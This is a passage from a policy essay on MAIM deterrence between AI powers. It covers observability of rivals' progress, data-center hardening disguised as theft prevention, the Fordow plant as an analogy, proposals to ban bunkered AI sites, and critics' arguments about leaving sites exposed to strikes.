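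*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that would tap an AI cluster's cables and record evidence of its traffic for later checking, without relying on the AI chips. The design is still schematic, and a device that reads all of a lab's traffic would itself be a very attractive target for thieves.

A lab might also use special chips to prove that a training run met agreed rules without disclosing the run's settings, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes. The proof would cover only data centers with these chips, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared sites.

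### Whether rivals can observe the progress that matters

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that even a good view of chips and data centers would not show how close a country was to superintelligence. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much, and they do not appear in satellite images. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed it with much less infrastructure than American labs used.

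He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that work spread over many labs is hard to follow. A leading state also has an incentive to publish false information that understates its progress. Spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it, so the monitoring itself could cause a crisis.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States may miss a breakthrough that lets China achieve dominance, or it may start a needless war because it thinks chips stockpiled for a national cloud service are part of a bid for superintelligence.

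False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a government watches 100 large sites, of which one is doing dangerous work. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging that site and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. They would flag about five harmless sites on average, and a flagged site would have only about a 15 percent chance of being the dangerous one. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, that chance would rise to about 90 percent.

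Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacking anyway. In their view, MAIM at least recommends graded responses and inspections, and the threat of sabotage could push states to accept them.

They are right that ignorance would be dangerous without MAIM. But MAIM also encourages governments to prepare attacks and to see them as justified, so a mistaken estimate would be more likely to lead to an attack. Their answer also depends on the inspection tools being ready in time. Arnold objects that AI inspectors don't yet exist and might not until AI has passed the critical thresholds, and the 2026 research supports him on the first point.

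Arnold's argument is weaker when the danger is a huge automated research staff. Counting a country's chips gives a rough limit on how many AI researchers it could run, although better techniques keep raising that limit. If a lab secretly matched the historical threefold annual gain in efficiency, a rival that assumed it was still using last year's methods would underestimate the lab's capabilities by far more than Epoch's usual error in measuring power.

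Governments could start by limiting what they can already count, such as the number and size of large campuses. The naval powers did this with large warships in the 1920s and spent less on them for more than a decade, but they kept competing in aircraft, which they couldn't monitor as easily. A limit on campuses would similarly give AI companies a stronger incentive to compete on algorithms.

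## Theft prevention as a cover for hardening

An owner could use theft prevention as a cover for making a site harder to bomb, because satellites and inspectors can establish what has been built but not why. A lab that follows the SL5 rules has good reasons to build windowless rooms, unbroken walls and guarded gates, and to turn visitors away. Behind those walls, the owner could harden the site gradually and explain each change as protection against thieves. This would undermine MAIM by letting a state escape mutual vulnerability.

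An owner might be able to harden its site against a strike in four years without stating that purpose. In the first year, it builds windowless rooms to the SL5 draft's specifications. In the second, it moves the weight enclave into a basement, because soil blocks stray signals. In the third, it brings the generators and cooling equipment inside the same walls, to keep outside contractors away from them. In the fourth, it opens a second campus so that a fire can't stop its work. A security auditor would probably accept each explanation. But the changes also make a strike less likely to succeed, because they make the chips harder to reach, protect the equipment the chips depend on and speed up the owner's recovery.

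The deception works only if outsiders can't infer the motive from the building. Governments have argued since 2009 about what motive to infer from Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

### Fordow and Iran's explanation for it

An enrichment plant uses centrifuges to concentrate the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make fuel for power stations, at up to 5 percent concentration, or material for bombs, at about 90 percent. The plant's purpose is therefore as hard to see from outside as a data hall's.

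Satellite images showed construction at Fordo, about 20 kilometers north of Qom, between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran told the agency about the enrichment plant there on September 21, 2009, and cited its right to protect sensitive facilities by "passive defense", a military term for measures such as burial and dispersal. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The White House called the plant "very heavily protected, very heavily disguised", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*.

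Inspectors visited in late October and found space for about 3,000 centrifuges, none yet installed, and a utilities building with transformers and water chillers. Iran then explained in a letter that, because of growing threats of attack, it had prepared protected "contingency centers" for various organizations. Its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the threatened targets, so its nuclear agency had asked for one of these centers to keep enrichment going if Natanz was bombed. Iran said the agency had received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007.

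The IAEA still had questions about the plant's purpose, and some member states alleged that design work had begun in 2006. The dates mattered because in March 2007 Iran had stopped applying a rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Inter Press Service, a news agency, thought the inspectors' report supported Iran, since a decision in mid-2007 contradicted the American charge that Iran had been working on a secret plant for years. The earlier digging doesn't settle the dispute, because Iran says workers dug the tunnels before anyone decided to put centrifuges in them, and satellite images of a tunnel entrance can't show what the tunnel will be used for.

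Many observers saw the location as evidence of a weapons program, because the plant was near a Revolutionary Guard base with air defenses. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, pointed out that the plant's size suited neither weapons nor reactor fuel well. Its 3,000 centrifuges would have needed almost a century to make a year's fuel for one large reactor, and more than three years to turn natural uranium into enough material for one simple bomb. Starting with uranium that Natanz had already enriched would have been faster.

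The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that the plant was also too small to be a convincing backup for Natanz, and that Iran was therefore probably planning more sites like it. The objection depends on what a backup has to replace. Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of the 3,936 centrifuges running at Natanz that November, but only a small fraction of the roughly 50,000 that Iran planned to install there.

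Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow and let inspectors watch the site. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the following year. For almost four years, Iran did none of the enrichment there that had worried other governments, but the plant was as well protected as ever.

### The June 2025 strikes and what followed

American planners had been preparing to bomb Fordow since 2009. In a briefing transcribed in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), General Caine said that one officer, later joined by a colleague, had studied the site for more than 15 years. They examined its geology, ventilation shafts and electrical systems, and the rock that workers dumped outside. Because no existing bomb could destroy the site, they worked with industry on the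 30,000-pound GBU-57.

Even that bomb could not simply break through the mountain. It can reportedly penetrate 60 meters of ground, while Fordow was reportedly at least 80 meters down, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). On June 22, 2025, American bombers therefore aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete a few days earlier. Caine said that the first bomb at each shaft removed the concrete, the next four went down into the plant, and the sixth was a spare in case another failed.

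A leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback to Iran's nuclear program from the strikes at a few months, while the Pentagon settled on one to two years, according to *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (Croucher, 2026). *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) found little activity at Fordow five months after the attack. Iran had filled in the bomb holes, soil still blocked the entrances, and the plant couldn't operate without new ventilation.

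The Jerusalem Post reported that the 2026 war added little damage to enrichment sites that the United States and Israel had already hit. Around Fordow, the attackers concentrated on air defenses and a research center, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The plant's four entrances were still buried in mid-May, and images released in June showed new obstacles on the roads to them. As of mid-November, Iran still had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

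### What Fordow shows about defensive explanations

Iran had real grounds to fear an attack, since Israel and the United States eventually bombed both Natanz and Fordow. But citing that fear reassured nobody who was worried about an Iranian bomb, because Iran wanted to protect the enrichment itself. An AI company could just as truthfully say that it feared missiles, but a rival that feared the company's project would conclude only that the company wanted the project to survive an attack.

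Caine drew a much stronger conclusion from the construction. He said that "you do not build a multilayered underground bunker complex" for centrifuges with any peaceful purpose, and that the two officers had known from the first days what Fordow was for. He was celebrating a successful mission, and the inspectors who had been inside in 2009 were much less certain. But his remark shows how an adversary's military may interpret a bunker, and two officers who interpreted Fordow that way spent 15 years working out how to destroy it.

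Sabotage and bombing also gave Iran reasons to dig more. After an explosion, apparently Israel's work, wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran announced an underground replacement nearby, at the site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. In February 2026, shortly before the war, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reported that Iran had fortified two entrances there and buried three more at Isfahan, another nuclear site. The United States responded by testing munitions that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). Covert sabotage is the second rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, after spying, and an AI lab that suffered it might harden its facilities as Iran did.

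Outsiders still don't know what Pickaxe Mountain is for. After studying six years of radar and satellite images, CSIS listed three likely uses: assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium, and other work related to nuclear weapons. Analysts estimate its depth at 80 to 100 meters from the amount of rock removed, but digging a level tunnel can produce as much rock as digging a descending one. Croucher argues that this uncertainty protects Iran better than the granite does, because even after a successful strike an attacker can't be sure that nothing survived.

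The comparison with AI fails in several respects:

- **Treaty duties.** Iran had agreed to report its nuclear plants, so keeping Fordow secret was evidence against it whatever its purpose. No treaty requires a state to declare a data center, and a company that keeps quiet about one may only be hiding it from competitors.
- **Size and heat.** The motors of 3,000 early centrifuges probably draw less than a megawatt. A frontier campus can draw a thousand times as much, and the heat has to leave the mountain.
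- **Doubt after a strike.** Centrifuges could restart in a sealed cavern without anyone noticing. A large data center would have to give off heat again, so a rival with infrared sensors could probably tell whether it was back at work.
- **Retaliation.** Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer the attack. The United States and China do.

An underground data center would also need much larger air shafts than Fordow, where the shafts were the weak point, because it has far more heat to remove. Removing a gigawatt of heat with outside air that warms by 15°C would take about 55,000 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, the exhaust shafts would need a combined opening of about 5,500 square meters, most of a soccer field. Water cooling would need much smaller openings. If the water warmed by 10°C, it would take about 24 cubic meters per second, but that is the flow of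 a small river, and a rival could bomb the intakes.

### Data centers already underground

In 2021, Oracle opened a cloud data center about 50 meters beneath a Jerusalem technology park. Oracle's manager for Israel said services would keep running even if a rocket, missile or car bomb hit the site. The data center reportedly has 14,000 square meters of floor space, which would hold a few tens of megawatts of equipment at the density of a frontier campus.

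In 2018, the Chinese internet company Tencent began using tunnels in a hill in Guizhou province. It planned the site for 300,000 servers, which would draw about 120 megawatts at 400 watts each. Tencent advertised the hill's concealment and protection, but the tunnels also draw in cool mountain air, which makes cooling cheaper. In Norway, the Lefdal Mine data center occupies a former mineral mine and cools its servers with water from a fjord. Its operators say it could grow to more than 200 megawatts, and they advertise cheap renewable power as well as physical security.

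These sites are much larger than the bunkers that banks use for backup tapes, though even 200 megawatts is only about a sixth of the capacity of the biggest campus in Epoch AI's database. They also show that Caine's rule is too strict for data centers, since a company may build underground to protect against rocket fire from neighbors, or because a disused mine is cool and cheap.

None of these owners needed to use theft as an excuse. Oracle cited rockets, and the UAE's plans for interceptors, jammers and mountain sites followed Iran's attacks. A government that wanted to hide its real reason for hardening would probably do better to cite a threat from a third country. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it said it needed defenses against terrorists and rogue states. Russia never accepted that the interceptors later built in Romania and Poland were not meant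 to stop Russian missiles.

### Features that theft prevention can't explain

An outsider can compare each visible feature with what a security team would need to stop thieves. The entries in the table are inferences from how the protections work.

| Feature | What theft prevention explains | Other harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Windowless basement rooms | All of it | Scarce land |
| Tens of meters of rock overhead | Nothing beyond the first few meters | A cheap, cool disused mine |
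| Defenses against ballistic missiles | Nothing | A hostile neighbor |
| Buried cooling and power | Very little, since guards and isolated controls would do | Storms, or a hostile neighbor |
| Bends or barriers at tunnel entrances | Very little | A hostile neighbor |
| A duplicate campus | Nothing, since it gives thieves another target | Fires, power cuts and growing demand |
| A second set of chips left idle | Nothing | Very few, given what chips cost |

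Some features that protect against strikes are easy to recognize. The entrances at Pickaxe Mountain have a U-shaped bend that could stop a missile from flying straight in and would weaken the shock wave from an explosion. At Isfahan, Albright and colleagues identified barriers up to 4 meters thick that force vehicles to take a curved path to the tunnel. A bend does little to stop a thief on foot, so a security team has little reason to build one. Iran also scattered at least 19 chillers around Natanz after the 2025 strikes, probably because they are valuable and hard to replace. An AI lab that scattered its spare cooling equipment in the same way would be preparing for an attack from the air.

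An owner who gradually hardens a site under the pretext of preventing theft runs out of excuses before gaining much protection. A basement and a thick concrete roof might stop a cheap drone, but not a bomb that can penetrate 60 meters. To withstand a major power, the owner needs deep rock, protected cooling and a reserve elsewhere, and can't justify any of those as protection against thieves.

Depth is harder to judge than air defense because the rock hides it. An underground hall for a 1-gigawatt campus, with 4 million square feet of floor and a 6-meter ceiling, would mean removing about 2.2 million cubic meters of rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so at 10 cubic meters per truck, the work would take about 330,000 truckloads, or 300 a day for three years. A hall for 24,000 chips would need only about 12 truckloads a day, and analysts could mistake the work for an ordinary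 basement. Converting an old mine might leave no pile of excavated rock. The deception is therefore most plausible for small halls, which give the owner the least computing power.

### Telling fear from ambition

A lab's visible features can rule out theft prevention as the whole explanation for its hardening, but they can't show whether an owner who expects bombs fears an unprovoked attack or is planning something that would provoke one. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look to another like preparations for attack, and the second state takes precautions of its own. Shelters usually ease the dilemma because they can't be used to attack. Under MAIM they make it worse, because a bunker could protect a project until it threatens everyone else.

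Suppose a rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an American lab worries only about theft, an 8 percent chance that it fears an attack, and a 2 percent chance that it is making a bid for dominance. The lab then buries its campus. The rival thinks a lab worried only about theft would do this 1 percent of the time, and a lab with either of the other motives would do it 40 percent of the time. The rival should now put the chance of a bid for dominance at about 16 percent and the chance that the lab fears an attack at about 65 percent. Both are about eight times as high as before, and fear of an attack is still four times as likely as a bid for dominance.

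In the Gulf, the same bunker is weaker evidence that its owner wants dominance. If 60 percent of owners there fear an attack, 2 percent want dominance and the rest worry only about thieves, seeing an owner build underground raises the chance that it wants dominance only from 2 percent to about 3 percent. These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how Iran's strikes have made hardening more difficult to interpret, by giving more owners an innocent reason for it.

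Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state can cause alarm without building a bunker, because "rumors alone can spark fears" about its plans. The disclosure of Fordow spread such fears by making the IAEA less confident that Iran had no other secret plants, although Iran said it had none.

Inspections can show that a suspicion is unfounded. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The two governments negotiated a visit, along with food aid, and in May 1999 an American team found a large complex of empty tunnels. A data center full of working chips would be harder to clear than empty tunnels, since inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

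Hendrycks and Khoja don't treat hardening alone as proof of hostile intent. They say other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps" if the state also refuses talks and continues despite several rounds of escalation.

But a frightened government might do all of this too. If a rival had already sabotaged its training runs, the government would have good reason to build stronger walls. It might also refuse inspections for fear that the inspectors would choose targets, as Iraq feared in the 1990s. The escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja want to use as a test could therefore cause the behavior they would count as a failure.

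A frightened owner, unlike an ambitious one, can keep its roof and let inspectors confirm that the forbidden work isn't happening under it. Assurances without inspections are much weaker evidence. In September 2025, Iran's president said that satellite images couldn't reveal what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and called for inspectors to check, while his government kept them out.

### A ban on AI data centers in bunkers

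A ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines could spare governments some of this guesswork. Barnett and Scher raise the idea as a research question but don't work out its terms. They think early agreements against secrecy may be critical, because without them states may suspect each other of running hidden projects.

The first difficulty is deciding what to ban. A rule against every underground data center would close Oracle's and Tencent's sites and many banks' backup sites, and two governments would struggle to impose it on a third country such as Norway. A limit on underground AI chips would be more precise. But if the limit were 10 megawatts per site, enough for about 6,000 chips, an owner could build four legal bunkers and have the 24,000 chips for a large training run. The agreement would also need to limit each country's total.

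A ban on bunkers would also have to cover campuses abroad. If the United States and China banned them only at home, an American company could bury its largest cluster in the UAE and cite the threat from Iran as the reason. Exempting countries under threat would be fair to them, but it would create an obvious loophole.

Putting a data center in a submarine would solve some of the problems of burying it. A large missile submarine's reactor can supply roughly the 40 megawatts that 24,000 chips need, and the sea would carry away the heat. Fitting 3,000 servers into the hull would be much harder. Governments would give up very little by banning such vessels today, since nobody is known to be planning one.

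A ban on putting AI chips in bunkers could work only for huge clusters, because a finished model can run on 16 chips. Huge clusters are also the easiest to detect, through their heat, power lines and excavation.

A duty to report construction would help expose gradual hardening. Under the nuclear rule that Iran stopped applying, a state has to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it and add details as the design develops. An AI version could require owners to declare any large data center they planned to put under more than, say, 5 meters of cover. A basement enclave would remain legal, but an owner who kept digging would have to declare it or break the agreement.

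Rivals could then object without having to prove a motive. The IAEA did this in 2009, when it found that Iran should have reported its Fordow plant much earlier, even by Iran's own dates. Iran finished the plant anyway, and a state that wanted a bunker badly enough could renounce an AI agreement too. But Iran stopped applying the reporting rule about four years before it planned to start operating the plant. That much notice would give a rival time to negotiate, or to strike before the bunker's roof was on.

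## The case against leaving AI sites unhardened

A ban on bunkers is worthwhile only if states are safer when rivals can hit their AI sites. MAIM's supporters think they are. Their view is correct only if the threat of a strike is believable, a strike would leave the owner worse off than stopping voluntarily, both sides are exposed, and other attackers can't take advantage of that exposure. Critics have challenged all of these assumptions.

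### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would strike a country that might answer with nuclear weapons. Delaney adds a technical reason in his solo essay for IAPS. American observers apparently have no way to tell that a strike with China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, is not nuclear. A missile fired at a data center in Texas would look like the start of a nuclear war for the half hour or so it took to arrive.

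AI development also lacks a clear moment that would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, early-warning systems show who fired, and both sides know that enough weapons would survive for a devastating reply. But an American lab could hand over its research to AI models gradually, so China would never have a much better reason to strike than it had the day before. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if key people already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word." A president who had never heard of the doctrine might mistake sabotage meant as a warning for the start of a war.

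Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A rival would need to hit that many to cripple an industry, but it might stop a single training run by hitting one campus. His objection will be stronger if labs learn to spread their largest runs over many sites.

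A nuclear arsenal evidently doesn't protect a country's data centers from every enemy. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, and days later hit another that Sberbank was building, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. But the two countries had been at war for years, and Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers, so the attacks are weak evidence that China would strike the United States in peacetime.

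Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can begin with much milder acts than a missile strike. Military hackers already prepare cyberattacks on rivals as part of their job. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

This makes MAIM more believable, but it doesn't justify leaving sites unhardened. Concrete and interceptors don't stop hackers, so China would keep its most believable options however well the US protected its campuses. Leaving sites unhardened mainly preserves the option of a missile strike, the least believable threat. A defender of MAIM could answer that a cyberattack is frightening partly because something worse may follow, and that a government could more easily ignore a cyberattack if it knew its buildings were safe.

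Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. By the same estimates, there is about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the attacks cause that delay but the United States refuses to back down, leaving two nuclear powers in an unresolved confrontation.

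### Giving up a project or losing it

Even a believable threat of attack may not deter a state from developing AI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that halts its AI development faces "essentially the same costs" as one that is attacked, because it loses the program either way. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

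David Abecassis makes a related argument in his essay for MIRI. A threat deters only if it outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, describes the prize as world dominance, but sabotage would usually cause only a delay.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and making an attempt subtracts 10. If the rival has a 66 percent chance of stopping the project, an attempt is worth (0.34 × 100) − 10 = 24, so the state goes ahead. To deter the state, the rival would have to threaten to do further harm after stopping the project, such as imposing sanctions or attacking ports. The table gives the smallest further harm that would make an attempt not worthwhile.

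| Rival's chance of stopping the project | Further harm needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | None |
| 80% | 12.5 |
| 66% | 36 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 36% | 150 |

Political scientists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an effort fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens further harm. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial toward punishment because denial alone doesn't impose a large enough loss, and he considers punishment much more likely to escalate. The table supports him, but it also gives the best argument for leaving sites unhardened. If hardening cuts the rival's chance of success from 66 to 36 percent, the rival has to threaten about four times as much further harm for the same deterrent effect.

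Rehman and colleagues' comparison also fits some attacks better than others. An owner that voluntarily stops dangerous research keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers. If a missile destroys the campus, the owner may lose $30 billion of buildings and equipment. A cyberattack that ruins a training run but leaves the chips intact is closer to a voluntary stop. A state that stops voluntarily may also get something in return. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow its own AI development too.

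Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but argue that deterrence would still be useful. Tying threats of sabotage to fully automated AI research would give the state a reason to choose less risky methods. The state would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

That second benefit is hard to reconcile with advice not to harden, because a rule against protecting sites would speed up a race if protecting them slows it. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that they want to make each state choose between working fast in the open and working slowly under cover. But the main drawback of building underground is delay, since an underground shell might add only about 13 percent to the cost of a campus. A state could avoid much of that delay by starting to dig well before it needed the space.

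The threat of attack could even encourage haste, because, as Mazarr argues, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. Abecassis thinks the threat could also discourage haste, because governments are often cautious and might abandon a huge investment they were likely to lose, even when the average payoff favored continuing. He would set the trigger for a response much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centers, so that a rival could see a violation and respond before anyone was close to superintelligence.

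### Who loses more when both sides are exposed

Two sides that are equally exposed to strikes can suffer unequal losses. Suppose the leader in AI has ten large campuses and can replace one in a year. The laggard has two and needs four years to replace one, because it can't buy the best chips. If each side destroys one of the other's campuses, the leader loses a tenth of its capacity for a year, while the laggard loses half for four years. The laggard then has more reason to avoid an exchange of strikes.

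Hardware lost in a strike may be hard to replace. Ukraine hit the data centers that house Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing those chips.

A country with little AI to lose may be harder to restrain. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI sites, since it can't otherwise compete. A Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russia would therefore lose little that mattered in the race if the United States carried out a threat to destroy its data centers. A promise between the two countries to leave AI sites unhardened would be close to a one-sided American concession.

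Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States might not want to abandon a bid for dominance that could make the world more liberal and democratic. Accepting MAIM would lower the risk of war and give the United States some protection from a rival's reckless project, but American officials who expect to win the race safely will see this as a poor trade.

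Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The nuclear powers left their cities exposed but protected the weapons they would need to retaliate, so neither could win by firing first. AI sites may come to resemble the weapons more than the cities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says it is plausible that data centers that train and run military AI will be attacked, and compares these centers to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. If both armies depended on exposed sites, each could gain an advantage by attacking first and would fear that the other was about to.

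Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they based MAIM on the features of AI, so it need not meet the conditions for nuclear deterrence. They are right that the nuclear analogy doesn't settle the matter, but states would be tempted to strike first whether or not it holds. One solution would be to protect the AI that an army needs in wartime and leave the large training campuses exposed. Small underground sites can already run finished models. A rival would still have to check that nobody was training a new model there.

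### Exposure to everyone else

An unhardened site is vulnerable to any attacker, not only the rival its owner has in mind. In March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared that companies and institutions in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology firms, including Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, were legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 财联社. In October, Iran's security chief warned that Iran would target data centers and the undersea cables connected to them if fighting resumed.

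Data centers are attractive targets in ordinary wars because so many services depend on them, and a pact between Washington and Beijing would not change that. Neither Iran nor Ukraine attacked data centers to stop a bid for AI dominance. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes on Yandex to have minimal effect on the global AI race, although they disrupted Russians' email, payments and navigation.

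Some of the hostility is domestic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a local news report that someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councilmember who had voted for a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS." According to The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, Rita Katz, founder of the private intelligence firm SITE, told WIRED that the firm had seen a notable spike in online threats to sabotage data centers. SITE sells such monitoring, and many people who make threats online never act on them. *AI Sovereignty* warns that foreign governments could stir up existing resentment, including opposition to the power and water projects that data centers need.

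MAIM doesn't require an owner to leave a site open to gunmen. A site could have guards, screened transformers and jammers for cheap drones, and still be within reach of a major power's missiles. Those defenses work well enough in Ohio, but a site in Abu Dhabi also faces Iran's ballistic missiles, and interceptors that could stop those would probably stop some of China's too.

### The Gladstone report and its evidence

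Some American advisers want protection against both theft and sabotage. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) call for data centers that security and intelligence agencies help design from the start. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the project and interviewed more than 100 specialists.

They claim that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. If the equipment lasts five years, six idle months would waste about $200 million of its value, nearly 7,000 times the cost of a $30,000 attack.

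The claim comes from a visit to a single data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000. When the visitors asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." Nobody tested the attack, and Harris and Harris understandably redacted the method and the component, so readers can't check whether it would work.

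In the 2013 attack on a California substation, gunmen did serious damage without expensive weapons, which makes the claim plausible. But repairs took less than a month, so a cheap attack doesn't always lead to a long outage. Harris and Harris say many critical components are on back order for years, though they accept that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

Their broader claims are harder to assess. Their claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier American lab rests largely on unnamed insiders, one of whom said colleagues joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab. They also cite publicly known thefts and break-ins, which show that China has a strong interest but not that it has succeeded everywhere. They prefer to value China's planned investment of 1 trillion yuan at $275 billion, rather than the $137 billion it comes to at the ordinary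 exchange rate. They disclose that the higher figure adjusts for lower Chinese prices, but imported chips don't cost less in China, so it probably overstates what the money can buy.

The central claim could be true without AI sites needing bunkers. An operator told Harris and Harris that "simple and cheap add-ons" could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Harris and Harris accept that nobody can make a site impenetrable. They want to make attacks difficult enough that the victim can identify the attacker and credibly threaten to retaliate. An owner could do much of that without making the site safe from missiles.

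The report also recommends that the American project support operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. The United States would then protect its own sites while sabotaging its rivals', which is the opposite of mutual vulnerability. A Chinese official who read the report would have good reason to harden Chinese data centers.

National security professionals have described a scenario that is a serious problem for MAIM. China might steal what it needs from an American lab that was close to superintelligence, sabotage the lab, and let Chinese companies finish the work. Sabotage would then help China win the race instead of preserving a balance. Better protection of weights and research secrets would make the theft harder, even at a site that a missile could still reach.

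Owners may have to decide whether to harden a site before they build it. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of data centers could become "stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary level of security. Much physical protection is probably also impossible to retrofit, since a company can't move a finished campus under a mountain. A country that leaves sites unhardened now may therefore be exposed to strikes for as long as it uses them.

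### Hardening and retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make it hard for rivals to judge the projects' progress or decide where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation. Delaney's essay gives similar advice to anyone who would rather the United States race than accept MAIM, and also recommends investing in distributed training. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

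The parts of this strategy conflict. A rival that can't see what a site is doing may assume the worst, and it will have years to act before the owner finishes building. Delaney also recommends convincing China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it, which would be difficult while the United States was hiding its AI projects and threatening massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race "would instead invite panic and uncontrolled escalation."

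Two of the critics at RAND have since developed less confrontational versions. Under Mazarr's, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium," the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch China's progress closely and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. It would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI industry so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favor a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster however the transition to AGI unfolds, and don't present this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

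The choice between these plans and MAIM depends heavily on how quickly one country could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so a country that fell behind would have time to respond, and no single advance would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If they are right, China could protect its data centers from sabotage and still be threatened by a rival whose AI had become far more capable.

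Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold that the danger comes from the race itself, and their reply applies to these critics too. The critics therefore need to show that a race between hardened sites would be safer than one between exposed sites, which means assessing the dangers of the hardened race as well as the danger of war in the exposed one.

The choice also depends on whether a delay would be useful. Delaney frames it around three possible outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't try to stop. Someone who thinks researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some strikes to get one. Someone who expects the problem to be easy, or who strongly objects to sharing the future with China, would accept far less risk of war for a delay.

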